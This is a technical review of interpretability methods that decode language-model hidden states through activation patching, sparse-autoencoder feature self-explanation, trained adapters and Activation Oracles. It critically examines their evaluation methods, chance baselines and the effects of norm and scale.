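The probe had very little to learn from. Half of the 12 tasks had fewer than 40 examples. The task about tools had 54 source prompts and 12 possible answers, so with a third of the data held out for testing, the probe saw about three examples per answer. The significance tests are also too optimistic, because they treat accuracies at different source layers as separate measurements. Neighbouring layers contain similar states for the same examples. (The paper's appendix describes a 40-layer model, but the p-values fit GPT-J's 28 layers.)

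As with any patch, the fact may have come from the receiving model rather than the patched vector. GPT-J could already name the largest city in the United States, so a vector that only identified the country would have been enough to produce the answer.

Accuracy was lower at late source layers, and nearly all the cases where the probe did better were at those layers. Ghandeharioun and colleagues think that late states shift towards predicting the next word, which makes other attributes harder to extract without necessarily deleting them. They cite earlier work on decoding relations with linear maps, where accuracy dropped in late layers unless the attribute was the next word.

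Distribution mismatch may also contribute to the decline. A late GPT-J state has about three times the norm of a typical early-layer state, so when it is patched into an early layer, the layers after the patch change its direction too little. Patching it at equal depth avoids this problem but leaves few layers to process it and lets later tokens attend to the original placeholder in more layers, so no target layer is ideal for a late state. Rescaling the states to the target layer's usual norm would show how much of the decline comes from the norm mismatch. Ghandeharioun and colleagues left a related idea, a more expressive adapter, for future work.

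### When any target layer counts

All the Patchscopes accuracies above depend on a generous scoring rule. For each source layer, the researchers tried every target layer and counted a success if any of the resulting texts contained the answer. In GPT-J, this gave Patchscopes 28 attempts for each source layer, compared with one for the probe.

Suppose that an uninformative vector has a 5% chance of producing the right answer at each target layer, and that the 28 attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success is then

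$$1 - 0.95^{28} \approx 0.76.$$

Real attempts are correlated because they all use the same source state and the same prompt, and a vector patched in after layer 10 passes through nearly the same remaining layers as one patched in after layer 11. If the first attempt produces the wrong city, the second will often produce the same one. If all 28 attempts always gave the same result, the chance of success would stay at 5%. The true figure is probably between 5% and 76%, and it also depends on the task. An uninformative vector could easily produce "liquid" in a prompt about a substance's phase, but it would seldom produce the name of a particular CEO.

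Measuring the chance level would require repeating the whole search with a vector that lacks the relevant information. Another subject's state from the same source layer is a good choice. For instance, one could patch the state for Japan into each of the 28 target layers and count how often "New York City" appears. This vector has a typical norm and mean for its layer, so it differs from the real one mainly in content. A random vector is a weaker control because it may disrupt the model so badly that no sensible answer comes out. Another safeguard is to choose one target layer using half of the examples and report its accuracy on the other half.

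Later studies searched even more widely. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied two-step queries such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the model must identify John Lennon before it can answer "Yoko Ono". They patched the state at "Imagine" from every source layer into every target layer and generated three texts each time. In the 40-layer LLaMA 2 13B, this gives roughly 120 attempts per source layer and 4,800 per query. The intermediate answer, here Lennon, appeared in at least one text for 49% of the queries that this model answered correctly. Since thousands of attempts still failed on each of the other queries, accidental hits on such specific names are probably uncommon. However, the 49% counts a query as a success if any attempt at any pair of layers succeeds, so it can't be compared directly with the accuracy of a single readout.

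Taking the earliest successful layer creates a similar problem, because one chance match in an early layer can determine the result. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, used Patchscopes on queries with up to four steps. In Llama 3 8B, the final answer to four-step queries became readable at the last token at layer 4.2 on average, while the first intermediate entity became readable at the subject only at layer 5.6. One would expect the opposite if the model worked through the steps in order. Liu and colleagues warn that text generated from shallow layers is noisy and can mention the right entity by accident. They reported results with and without filtering the outputs by sentence similarity. The inversion remained after filtering, which is some evidence that it's real, although filtering doesn't replace a search with an unrelated state.

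In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) did run a control with random vectors, on a different task. They had LLaMA 3.1 8B write out solutions to school maths problems, then patched the state at each token of a solution into the same layer of a prompt that asked for the answer alone. For 99.5% of problems, at least one patch gave the right answer. Without any patch, the model solved 8.7%, and the average success rate of individual patches ranged from 18% to 33% depending on the layer. Most of the gap between those averages and 99.5% comes from the number of patches tried on each problem. Patching a 100-token solution at every other layer already gives about 1,600 attempts.

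When Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced the states behind successful patches with random vectors of the same norm, 20.7% of those patches still gave the correct answer. This suggests that the vector's content matters in most successful patches, but not all. The target prompt included the maths problem, so a patch could help by getting the model to reason instead of giving a short answer. The test also used random vectors only in patches that had already succeeded. Running the whole search with random vectors could have solved many more problems at least once.

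This objection applies less to the comparison between correct and incorrect solutions, because both groups went through the same kind of search. Successful patches were denser when the written solution was correct. A randomly chosen correct solution had an 82% chance of having a higher density than a randomly chosen incorrect one.

### Describing people and things

To get longer readouts, Ghandeharioun and colleagues used a prompt that lists a few subjects with short descriptions, beginning "Syria: Country in the Middle East, Leonardo DiCaprio: American actor" and ending with "x". They took the state at the last token of a name and patched it over the state at "x" in the same layer.

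For "Diana, Princess of Wales" in Vicuna 13B, the states from layers 1 and 2 produced "Country in the United Kingdom", and the state from layer 3 produced "Country in Europe". Both describe Wales, the last word of the name. Layer 4 produced a title for female sovereigns and queens consort, and layer 5 the title of the Prince of Wales's wife. Layer 6 produced a description of Diana herself, with her dates and her marriage to Prince Charles. The sequence suggests that the state at "Wales" gradually incorporates the words before it. This is a simple case of content that depends on context, although Vicuna has also learned the full name well and can supply the biography once it has identified her.

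Some wrong descriptions in early layers show how the receiving model completes a fragment. For "Dwayne Johnson", the model described the states from layers 1 and 2 as the company Johnson & Johnson. These states probably contained little more than the word "Johnson", which the model completed into the most familiar phrase. The readout doesn't mean the model mistook the actor for a company.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues repeated the test on the 200 most popular and 200 least popular subjects in a question-answering dataset. They scored each description by its word overlap with Wikipedia's. Over the first ten layers of Vicuna 13B, the scores rose for about five layers and then slowly fell. Rare subjects scored much lower than popular ones throughout.

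### Traces of the placeholder

The fall after layer 5 may come from the placeholder "x". A patch after layer 7 leaves the placeholder's earlier states unchanged, so in the first seven layers each newly generated token attends to states that represent the letter "x". It attends to the patched state only from layer 8 onwards. With a patch after layer 2, new tokens would attend to the original placeholder in only two layers.

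Ghandeharioun and colleagues call this placeholder contamination. It has little effect on the first word of the answer, because that word comes from the patched position, whose current state the patch has fully replaced. It can affect later words, so it is a problem for descriptions but not for the next-token test, which needs only one word.

Some of the outputs fit this explanation very well. Patching the state for "Paris Hilton" produced a description of a hotel company at layers 2 to 4 and "Socialite and television personality" at layers 5 and 6. The output changed to "Placeholder for a variable or concept" at layer 7 and was "x is a placeholder" by layer 10. For "James Bond", the output at layer 10 combined the placeholder with the films, describing a variable that represents the number of a film in the Bond series.

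It's less clear how much of the average decline is due to contamination. Queen Victoria's description stayed correct through layer 10 in the same model, and the George Washington and *Titanic* examples also stayed on topic in Pythia 12B. The source and target layers also rose together in this experiment, so a change in the source states could have lowered the scores too.

Holding the target layer fixed separates the two effects. In *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?*, Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2024) patched states from every layer of a 40-layer model into the first layer of the same prompt, which nearly removes the original "x". They had another language model grade the descriptions and concluded that a model typically resolves a name before layer 20. This result is too rough to show whether the decline after layer 5 disappears, but the comparison is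 useful. Using a different placeholder or patching several layers at once could also reduce the contamination.

### Repairing two-step answers

Ghandeharioun and colleagues also used patching to correct a model's answers. To complete "The current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script", a model has to identify Microsoft and then name its CEO. They took the state at the end of the query, which should represent Microsoft, and patched it over the token just before "the company" in the same query. The model could then process the query as if it read "The current CEO of Microsoft".

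They started with 1,104 such queries and kept the 46 for which Vicuna 13B answered each step correctly when asked separately. Accuracy was 50% with the patch, 19.57% without it, and 35.71% when the instruction "Let's think step by step" was added instead.

The patched model again had far more attempts than the baselines, which had one each. A query counted as solved if any combination of source and target layers gave the answer, and a 40-layer model has up to 1,600 combinations. The step-by-step baseline also had only 20 tokens, hardly enough to reason and then answer. Its 35.71% score doesn't match a whole number of the 46 queries (15 of 42 would fit), so the researchers may have used a different number of queries for it. The queries also vary little, since 33 of the 46 start from the country a food comes from. Ghandeharioun and colleagues present the result as a proof of concept that relies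 on knowing how the query is built.

Biran and colleagues tested a related repair, called back-patching, which doesn't require such knowledge. They copied a state from a later layer to an earlier layer at the same position in the same prompt, so the model could process it again. Depending on the model and the position, this corrected 32% to 66% of the queries that the model had answered wrongly despite knowing both steps. They too counted a query as corrected if any pair of layers worked, and they note that the right pair isn't known in advance. A random disturbance might also correct some answers that were nearly right, so this experiment would need a control like the one for the maths problems.

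### How the target layer changes the readout

The grids of source and target layers are more informative than the best-over-layers totals because each cell shows the success rate for one fixed pair of layers. The grids also show where patching works despite the mismatch.

Patching into an early target layer leaves most of the network to turn the state into an answer and removes most of the original placeholder. In the attribute task, results were best when the source and target layers were both early to middle. In the two-step test on Vicuna, target layers 6 to 16 worked best with most source layers, and patches to the same or an earlier layer succeeded more often on average than patches to a later one. Back-patching also succeeded when it moved late states into early layers. A state can therefore be usable even when its norm is much larger than the target layer normally receives.

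The drawback is that later updates barely change the direction of a state with such a large norm, so it may keep its original next-word prediction instead of adapting to the target prompt. Later tokens still read a normalised copy of the state through attention, which may be why early patching works as well as it does for descriptions.

When the source and target layers are at **equal depth**, the patched state has the statistics that the target layer normally receives, though the surrounding text is different. This works well for single-token answers from about layer 10 upwards. Longer answers become less reliable as depth increases, because new tokens attend to the original placeholder in more layers. Hussein and colleagues recommend starting with equal depth, and using earlier target layers for open-ended descriptions. They also suggest putting the placeholder near the end of the prompt,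 so that fewer tokens use its original content.

**Late target layers.** A late patch leaves the model few layers in which to relate the state to the prompt. By then, the states in the rest of the prompt already contain information from the placeholder. Ghandeharioun and colleagues say late patches fail in the two-step test because the model has already processed "CEO of" and passed the result to the last token. An early state patched into a late layer may also have such a small norm that the next updates overwrite much of it.

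When a state is patched in at the very end of the network, the target prompt no longer affects the output and the patch becomes a logit lens. This still works for some late states. In LLaMA 2 13B, Biran and colleagues could read the intermediate entity from late source layers almost only when they patched the state in after the final layer. But this readout again gives only single tokens. Getting a full description of a late state requires moving it to an earlier layer, where its norm and orientation fit less well.

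## Injecting sparse autoencoder features and topic vectors: scale and small trained adapters

*SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) inserts hidden states from any layer at an early layer. Its prompt asks LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, an 80-layer model, to summarise a message, with five placeholder tokens in place of the message. At layer 3, the hidden state under study replaces the state at all five positions, without any adjustment to its norm or mean. Chen and colleagues hypothesise that this works because all layers add to the same residual stream and therefore share one representation.

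They tested the method on scenes from text-based games, where an object's condition depends on earlier events (for example, whether a chest ended up open or closed). They took the hidden state at the object's last mention and asked the model to choose between the two conditions. Accuracy was roughly 60% to 80%, about the same as a linear probe trained on 100 examples, and it was higher for states from later layers. Those states fit layer 3 worst, so the extra information they contain must have outweighed the worse fit. But guessing would score about 50%, and choosing between two given answers is much easier than describing a state freely.

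In a free description, the model often writes more than the vector supports. A vector that only stands for Mount Everest might produce "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", where the model has added everything after the name. Chen and colleagues therefore score each word $t_i$ by how much the inserted state $h$ raises its probability, given the prompt $I$ and the words so far:

$$\text{relevancy}(t_i) = P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i}, h) - P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i}).$$

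The words "tourist attraction" should get a low score, because they are likely after "Mount Everest" with or without the vector. A high score shows that a word depends on the vector, but a vector that fits poorly also changes the model's predictions, so the dependence might come from the poor fit.

### Feature directions and their missing length

A hidden state at least arrives with a length of its own. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature doesn't. An SAE is a separate network that learns to rebuild hidden states from a large set of fixed directions $w_i$, only a few of which are active at a time:

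$$h \approx b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i w_i.$$

The strength $z_i$ varies with the text, and many directions represent one recognisable thing, such as a word or a topic. Researchers usually label a feature by collecting the texts in which $z_i$ is largest and asking a language model what they have in common. Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024), in *Self-explaining SAE features*, tried to skip this step by asking Gemma 2B for the meaning of the word "X" and replacing the layer 2 state at "X" with $s\,w_i$, where $s$ is a scale they had to choose.

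At a low scale, the model gave many contradictory explanations. At a high scale, it gave empty ones, such as "a word, phrase, or sequence of words used to refer to something specific". The best scale differed from feature to feature. The model wrote fluently at every scale, so a reader who didn't know the feature couldn't tell good explanations from bad ones by their style.

The scale probably matters for the same reason as the norm of a patched state, because it determines how far each layer's update turns the vector. If a layer adds an update of norm 10 at a right angle, a vector at scale 1 turns by 84 degrees, one at scale 10 by 45, and one at scale 100 by 6. At scale 1, a single layer's output nearly replaces the feature. At scale 100, the vector keeps almost the same direction through many layers, so the model can hardly process it as it would a word. This would explain both kinds of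 failure, but it is an inference from the architecture. Kharlapenko and colleagues suggest only that a short vector gives too weak a signal.

A feature direction also lacks the mean of real hidden states, which $b_{\text{dec}}$ roughly captures, and no choice of $s$ can put it back.

### Choosing the scale

Kharlapenko and colleagues looked for measurements that would identify a good scale without anyone reading the explanations. One was self-similarity, the cosine between the feature direction and the layer 16 state at the prompt's last token. It shows whether the feature has reached the position from which the model starts its answer. But it keeps rising past the best scale, where the explanations have already become generic.

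Their other measurement is the entropy of the model's prediction for the first word of the answer, which is low when the model is confident. It often has a local minimum at scales between 30 and 50, near the best explanation, and grows at higher scales. Its lowest value overall is usually at a scale that is too small, sometimes zero. They combined the two, after normalising both, with a weight $\lambda$:

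$$\text{composite}(s) = \lambda\cdot\text{self-similarity}(s) - (1-\lambda)\cdot\text{entropy}(s).$$

The composite put the best scale among its top three much more often than either measurement alone. Low self-similarity at every scale was also a sign that the method had failed. Kharlapenko and colleagues say that a value above about 0.01 generally indicates success. But two random directions in Gemma 2B's 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.02, so exceeding this threshold is weak evidence by itself. Kharlapenko and colleagues also report a feature with high self-similarity that the model explained incorrectly.

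The evaluation used explanations generated at 32 scales between 0 and 200 for half of the features in one Gemma SAE, excluding features with low self-similarity. Llama 70B then judged whether the explanations agreed with the existing labels on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features. Agreement was about 51% with all 32 explanations and about 54% with the three that ranked highest on the composite.

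The researchers then read 100 of the disagreements. Under a lenient standard, the model's own explanation alone was right in 33 cases and the Neuronpedia label alone in 9. Under a stricter standard, the counts were 20 and 21. The standards differ mainly in how they treat explanations that convey a word's meaning without giving the word. The Neuronpedia labels were also a weak baseline, because GPT-3.5 had written them from a few example texts.

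In these experiments, the model often described meanings better than it identified tokens. It could explain some fairly abstract features, such as those for opposites and pairs of names. For a feature that responds to words starting with "Char", it described concepts such as gifts (from "charity") and beauty (from "charming"), which didn't reveal the shared prefix. Asking the model to repeat "X" four times, instead of explaining it, recovered some of these tokens.

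In the comments under *Self-explaining SAE features*, one reader noticed that explanations at high scales drifted towards letters of the alphabet, apparently because the placeholder "X" is a letter. A neutral placeholder gave more consistent results. This looks like the placeholder contamination seen with Patchscopes. Another reader suggested scaling the inserted vector to the average norm of the other tokens in the prompt. Later methods that train the receiving model, such as *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), do something close to this by adding the direction to the placeholder's state at a matched norm.

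Training the receiving model also removes most of the sensitivity to scale. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the layers of Gemma 3 27B above the insertion point to produce SAE labels. They varied the added vector's length from 0.1 to 1.0 times the typical norm at that position, retraining each time, and agreement with reference labels stayed between 53% and 56% on one of their main test sets. At 0.01 times the norm, agreement fell to 16%. Before training, the model scored 1.2%. The narrow range of scales that Kharlapenko and colleagues had to search for therefore seems to come mostly from using an untrained model rather than from the features.

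### A frozen model with a small trained adapter

In *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) froze the receiving model and trained only the adapter $f$. Their main model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, is both donor and receiver.

1. They scale the vector to length 1 and pass it through the adapter.
2. They ask the model for the meaning of a placeholder token, and replace that token's embedding with the adapter's output before the first layer.
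3. They compare the model's predictions with a known label, token by token, and adjust the adapter to make the label more likely.

Inserting the vector before the first layer rules out placeholder contamination.

The training pairs came from SAE features and topic vectors. The SAE features came from the Llama Scope and Goodfire collections, with labels written by a language model. To make the topic vectors, Pepper and colleagues ran a prompt such as "Tell me about bananas" for each of 49,637 Wikipedia article titles, took the layer-19 state at the last token before the answer, and subtracted the average over all topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote around 17 descriptions for each topic.

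They compared increasingly flexible adapters. The table gives results on held-out Llama Scope features from layer 19. The loss is the average negative log probability the model assigns to each token of the correct label. The last column converts this loss into the number of equally likely tokens that would produce it.

| Adapter | Formula | Trained numbers | Validation loss | Equivalent choices |
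|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | $h$ | 0 | 4.834 | 126 |
| Scale only | $\alpha h$ | 1 | 4.543 | 94 |
| Scale plus shift | $\alpha h + b$ | 4,097 | 1.787 | 6.0 |
| Scale plus shift, rank-4 term | $\alpha h + UV^\top h + b$ | 37,000 | 1.694 | 5.4 |
| Scale plus shift, rank-64 term | $\alpha h + UV^\top h + b$ | 528,000 | 1.619 | 5.0 |
| Rank-64 term and shift, no scaled copy | $UV^\top h + b$ | 528,000 | 1.646 | 5.2 |
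| Full matrix | $Wh + b$ | 16.8 million | 1.743 | 5.7 |

Here $U$ and $V$ are matrices with 4 or 64 columns, so the extra term can respond to only 4 or 64 directions in the input. Adding the shift to the scale-only adapter accounts for about 85% of the improvement from the identity to the best adapter.

A single scale shared by all features can do little, because the best scale varies between features. It also can't change the vector's direction, which is all that remains after the first normalisation. Adding a shift $b$ changes the direction. For an input $h$ of length 1 at a right angle to $b$, the vector $\alpha h + b$ makes an angle of $\arctan(\alpha/\lVert b\rVert)$ with $b$. If $\alpha h$ and $b$ have equal length, the inserted vector points halfway between the feature and the shift, so the first layer receives a very different input from the feature alone.

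### Does the shift correct the offset or teach the label style?

A constant could help by supplying the missing mean. A comparison with SAEVerbalizer shows why the mean matters here. For features from another model, Meng and colleagues train an affine map $A(h) = Wh + b$ between the two spaces, but then discard its constant, because for any direction $v$

$$A(h+v) - A(h) = Wv.$$

They add the result to a state that already has a normal mean. Pepper and colleagues replace the whole embedding, so the inserted vector has a normal mean only if the adapter provides one.

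But $b$ can also act like an instruction. The adapter has to make a feature readable and also make the model write in the style of the labels, which all end with a closing quotation mark and an end-of-turn marker. Without an adapter, the prompt leads the model towards dictionary definitions. For one Goodfire feature that responds to event-handling code, the untrained method at scale 1 gave "a small hill or mound of earth". A constant that makes the model write a short feature label and then stop would lower the loss on every example, even though it contains no information about the feature.

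Pepper and colleagues tested what the shift contains by giving the adapters a vector of zeros, so that only $b$ entered the model. The Llama Scope adapter produced "references to specific locations and their characteristics". The Goodfire adapter produced a sentence about the assistant providing a list of options, in keeping with its training labels. The adapter trained on Wikipedia topics described the Russian composer of *Eugene Onegin*. The shift therefore carries the style of the labels and some of their typical content. In practice, a topic adapter can therefore name a specific and plausible topic when the input contains nothing.

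In another experiment, they converted all the Goodfire labels to capital letters and trained a scale-plus-shift adapter on them. They then varied the length of the input vector, which changes how much it contributes to the sum relative to $b$. To check the content of each generated label, they had the model write short conversations that fit it and measured the hit rate, the percentage of conversations that activated the feature.

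| Input scale | Labels in capitals | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100.0% | 12.6% |
| 0.8 | 99.9% | 28.3% |
| 1.3 | 99.4% | 40.7% |
| 2.1 | 80.1% | 42.8% |
| 3.4 | 16.8% | 38.5% |
| 5.5 | 1.4% | 24.6% |

At a small scale, the shift dominates and the labels have the right style but little specific content. For the event-handling feature, the label at scale 0.5 was about the assistant explaining how to use a new concept. At scales 1.3 and 2.1 it was about event handling and callbacks. At 5.5 the adapter's output resembled an untrained readout, and the model described a preposition.

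Between scales 2.1 and 3.4, the share of labels in capitals fell from 80% to 17%, while the hit rate fell only from 42.8% to 38.5%. The model can therefore identify the feature without following most of the learned style. But the inserted vector still includes $b$ at scale 3.4, so $b$ could be supplying a useful mean even though it no longer controls the capitals.

A single scale-plus-shift adapter for Llama Scope features from all 32 layers had a hit rate of 65.7%, compared with 64.7% for 32 separate adapters and 41.0% without training. Pepper and colleagues suggest that the shift may mostly steer the model's writing instead of correcting a difference between layers. The experiment does little to distinguish these explanations, because both predict that one shift should be enough. SAE directions don't contain the mean of their source layer, so there is no layer-specific offset to remove.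 They lack the embedding layer's mean, which is the same for all of them.

The loss exaggerates how much better the readouts became. Scale plus shift reduced perplexity by a factor of 21, but raised the hit rate on the same Llama Scope features only from 30.1% to 46.1%. The untrained method got help with its scale in the hit-rate test, but much of the difference between the two measures probably comes from style, which affects the loss far more than the hit rate. The 85% can't be divided between style and restoring the mean without testing two more adapters. An adapter that always outputs $b$, with no input vector, would show how far style and typical content alone can lower the loss. An adapter with $b$ fixed to the average token embedding would show how much of the improvement comes from restoring the mean.

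### Why the full matrix overfits on SAE features

The full matrix includes every other adapter in the table as a special case, so it could have matched the best of them. Its loss reached 0.64 on its training features, equivalent to fewer than two equally likely choices per token, but was 1.743 on new features. Stopping early didn't bring it level with the adapter with a rank-64 term. After one pass through the data, the full matrix had a validation loss of 1.691, compared with 1.661 for that adapter.

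A matrix can map 4,096 linearly independent vectors to any 4,096 outputs. SAE directions spread over nearly all the dimensions of the space, and the training set has only tens of thousands of them, so the matrix can come close to storing a separate output for each feature. The scaled copy of $h$ in the smaller adapters prevents most of this because it treats all directions alike, and it also preserves information that a narrow matrix would drop. At rank 4, removing the scaled copy raises the loss from 1.694 to 2.002.

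For topic vectors, by contrast, the full matrix had the lowest validation loss of all the adapters, 1.160 compared with 1.366 for scale plus shift. About 200 dimensions hold more than 90% of the variance in these vectors. Within such a subspace, the matrix effectively has about $200 \times 4{,}096 \approx 0.8$ million trainable parameters instead of 16.8 million, and there are almost 50,000 topics to fit them to.

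The topics also had more labels per vector, which could have prevented overfitting. To check this, Pepper and colleagues trained on topics with a single label each, and the validation loss still fell throughout. With six labels per SAE feature, the full matrix still overfitted before finishing its first pass through the data. The number of dimensions is therefore the more likely explanation, although topic vectors and SAE features also differ in other ways.

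### Reading topics

To score a topic readout, Pepper and colleagues used a separate text-embedding model to find which of the roughly 50,000 topics was closest to the generated description. Recall@1 is the share of cases in which the closest topic was the right one. With no scale tuning, recall@1 on held-out topics was 82.9% for the full matrix and 0.04% for the untrained method. The untrained method's low score is partly due to a bad scale, but choosing the best of six scales for each topic raised it only to 1.3%.

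They also tried a request that doesn't use the usual name of its subject: "Tell me about propagating gradients back through a neural network." Four of the five readouts named backpropagation, and the fifth was about automatic differentiation in deep learning. So the adapter had made a concept readable, not just a token from the prompt. But the test is quite close to the training data. The prompt has the same form as the training prompts and contains the words "propagating" and "back", and the answer is a well-known topic with a standard name.

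Results in other models show how much depends on orientation. The table gives recall@1 for topic-trained adapters, each allowed the best of six scales.

| Model | Untrained | Scale plus shift | With rank-64 term | Full matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3% | 79.4% | not reported | 93.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | not reported | 46.9% | 74.1% | 81.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.02% | 8.3% | 51.3% | 52.6% |

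Scale plus shift can move all vectors together, but it can't turn one topic's direction relative to another's. Scale plus shift was nearly enough in Llama but not in Qwen, where the large gain from a rank-64 term suggests that a limited number of directions need to be re-expressed before the early layers can use them. So, at least for topics, whether a constant fixes most of the problem depends on the model.

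### Transfer to content outside the training set

Such an adapter would mainly be used to read vectors unlike those it was trained on. The next table shows how the Llama adapters did on each other's data. Detection F1, another measure of a feature label, combines the precision and recall of a judge model that uses the label to predict which texts activate the feature.

| Adapter and training data | Llama Scope hit rate | Llama Scope detection F1 | Goodfire hit rate | Topic recall@1 |
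|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale plus shift, Llama Scope | 46.1% | 0.706 | 52.1% | 8.7% |
| With low-rank term, Llama Scope | 44.6% | 0.722 | 42.1% | 0.8% |
| Scale plus shift, Goodfire | 47.6% | 0.677 | 59.2% | 8.4% |
| Scale plus shift, topics | 39.3% | 0.519 | 47.0% | 79.4% |
| Full matrix, topics | 22.1% | 0.362 | 32.0% | 93.7% |
| Untrained | 30.1% | 0.577 | 36.4% | 1.3% |

The full matrix trained on topics performs best on topics and worst on SAE features, where it does worse than no adapter. Scale plus shift is somewhat less accurate on topics but transfers much better. Adding the low-rank term lowers the loss on the dataset it was trained on but makes transfer worse.

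The 200 dimensions explain this pattern. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the adapter's output, the gradient with respect to its matrix $W$ is $g h^\top$, so a training vector $h$ only constrains how $W$ maps directions present in $h$. Topic vectors contain very little of most directions, so they barely constrain how $W$ maps those directions. (The optimiser rescales each entry separately, so $W$ may still change there, but the data don't determine how.) SAE features use nearly all the directions, so a matrix fitted to topic vectors maps much of their content almost arbitrarily.

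The same would apply to abstract content that differs from encyclopedia topics. In the story where Paris is an elderly dog, the hidden state might hold the city's usual associations within the 200 dimensions and the facts about the dog partly outside them. With a full matrix, the model could then confidently describe the French capital. Scale plus shift would at least pass on the other directions unchanged, although the model might not be able to use them. The 90% figure doesn't show where such content lies, because an important distinction can account for little variance.

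Even scale plus shift doesn't transfer reliably from topics to SAE features. In Llama, the version trained on topics had a higher hit rate on SAE features than the untrained method but a lower detection score. In Gemma-2-9B, its hit rate was also lower, at 17.1% compared with 28.5%. If the shift only restored a missing mean, it should help with any vector that lacks one. The poor transfer in Gemma suggests that the learned preference for topic-like answers can outweigh that benefit.

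Within a dataset, an adapter can do better than the labels it was trained on. In Llama-3.3-70B, the adapter with a low-rank term had a hit rate of 69.7% on held-out Goodfire features, against 60.4% for the best of the original label and five paraphrases. Pepper and colleagues compare this to a regression line, which can be more accurate than the noisy points it was fitted to. But the hit rates come from choosing the best of six labels for each feature by checking them against the SAE. Someone reading an unknown hidden state can't make that check and still has to choose the scale.

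Trained adapters also change the effect of scale. In the 2024 experiments, long vectors gave generic explanations. With a trained adapter, short vectors give generic labels because $b$ dominates the adapter's output, and longer vectors give more specific ones until the readout breaks down. For one feature, a low scale gave "Technical code documentation and explanatory text", and a higher one gave a label about a variable in CMake, a tool for building software. The broad label was better for recognising texts that activate the feature, and the specific one was better for writing them.

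### Bridge entities in two-step questions

SAE features and topic vectors each represent roughly one concept, but an ordinary hidden state mixes many. Pepper and colleagues tested whether the adapters could still find an intermediate answer, or bridge entity, in such a mixture. Given the prompt "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of", Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct immediately answers "Athens". The bridge entity is Plato, who appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

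They sampled 500 questions that the model could answer immediately and whose bridge entity it could name when asked directly. For each question, they generated descriptions from every layer and up to 20 token positions, ten times each. The bridge entity appeared in at least one description for 455 questions (91.0%) with the scale-plus-shift adapter trained on topics, compared with 282 (56.4%) with the untrained method.

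As with Patchscopes, these totals count a question as a success if any of its many descriptions names the entity. There were about 6,400 descriptions per question, so if each had an independent 0.04% chance of naming the entity by accident, about 92% of questions would count as successes. On questions where both methods succeeded, the actual rates were much higher, at 4.26% of all descriptions for the adapter and 0.38% for the untrained method. Accidents therefore can't explain most of the adapter's successes, but they may have added some questions with only a few hits, especially when the entity is common. Running the same search on states from unrelated questions would show how many.

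The results by token position don't serve as a control of this kind, even though detections are rare before the token that makes the answer inferable. Pepper and colleagues aligned the questions at the first position where detection exceeded 0.1%, which guarantees a low rate before that point.

Linear probes trained separately for each layer give better evidence that the information is in the hidden states. Pooled over all layers and positions, they found the bridge entity for 85.6% of the questions, compared with 91.0% for the adapter with the same number of guesses. Neither result proves that the model had worked out "Plato" while answering. A state that represents only the description "the author of *The Republic*" could lead the receiving model to write "Plato".

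The choice of training labels made a large difference. A scale-plus-shift adapter trained on Llama Scope features found the bridge entity for only 66.4% of the questions. It often described the current input token instead, even when given states from later layers. Many SAE labels are about particular tokens, whereas the other adapter was trained on topic labels to ignore the token and name the subject of the request.

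## Training the receiving model to read activations: LatentQA and Activation Oracles

An adapter changes the vector to suit a frozen model. Another approach is to leave the vector almost unchanged and fine-tune the receiving model on many inserted vectors until they become familiar input, as SAEVerbalizer did for SAE features. Fine-tuning can compensate for an unusual mean or orientation without anyone measuring it, because doing so lowers the training loss. It can also do things an affine map can't, such as treating the same vector differently depending on the question. But the answers then depend on what the training examples taught the model to say.

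### LatentQA

In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained a language model to answer open-ended questions about hidden states. They consider patching without training brittle because the target layer receives vectors from an unfamiliar distribution, and they argue that a trained model learns to handle the shift. Their procedure has four steps.

1. They give the donor model a conversation with an instruction that shapes its behaviour, such as to act like a pirate.
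2. They save the donor's hidden states at layer 15.
3. They insert these states at placeholder tokens near the bottom of a second copy of the model, followed by a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?"
4. They fine-tune the copy to give the known answer.

The training set had 16,732 examples. In some, the saved states come only from the user's message or the assistant's reply, not from the instruction itself. If the instruction is about pirates and the user asks how to boil an egg, the wording of the question doesn't reveal the instruction, so the copy has to find the instruction's effect on the states of later tokens. This trains it to read content that depends on context, which topic vectors and SAE labels do only incidentally.

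*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, also presents LatentQA as a remedy for the unfamiliar inputs in Patchscopes-style methods. The survey lists generalisation as a weakness, since a model trained on one kind of question may not be able to answer others.

### The training data of Activation Oracles

*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) used more source layers and more varied tasks. An Activation Oracle is a copy of the donor model fine-tuned to answer arbitrary questions about the donor's hidden states. For three states from layer 18, the prompt might be "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", where the first three question marks are placeholder tokens. The layer number lets the oracle treat states differently depending on their layer, much as the tuned lens has a separate map for each layer.

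The training states came equally from layers at 25%, 50% and 75% of the donor's depth. For the open models (Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B-IT and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct), the researchers used LoRA, which freezes each weight matrix and adds a trained low-rank correction. Switching the corrections off turns the oracle back into the donor, so one copy of the model in memory can produce the states and then read them. The roughly one million training examples covered three tasks.

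| Task | Examples | What the oracle has to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring text | 600,000 | The tokens just before or after those whose states it receives |
| Yes-or-no questions | 336,000 | An answer about, for instance, a text's sentiment, tense or truth |
| Questions about instructions | 64,000 | An answer from the LatentQA data |

The first task needs no labels, so researchers can make as many examples as they like from any text. The oracle never has to predict the tokens whose states it receives, so it can't succeed just by naming the current token.

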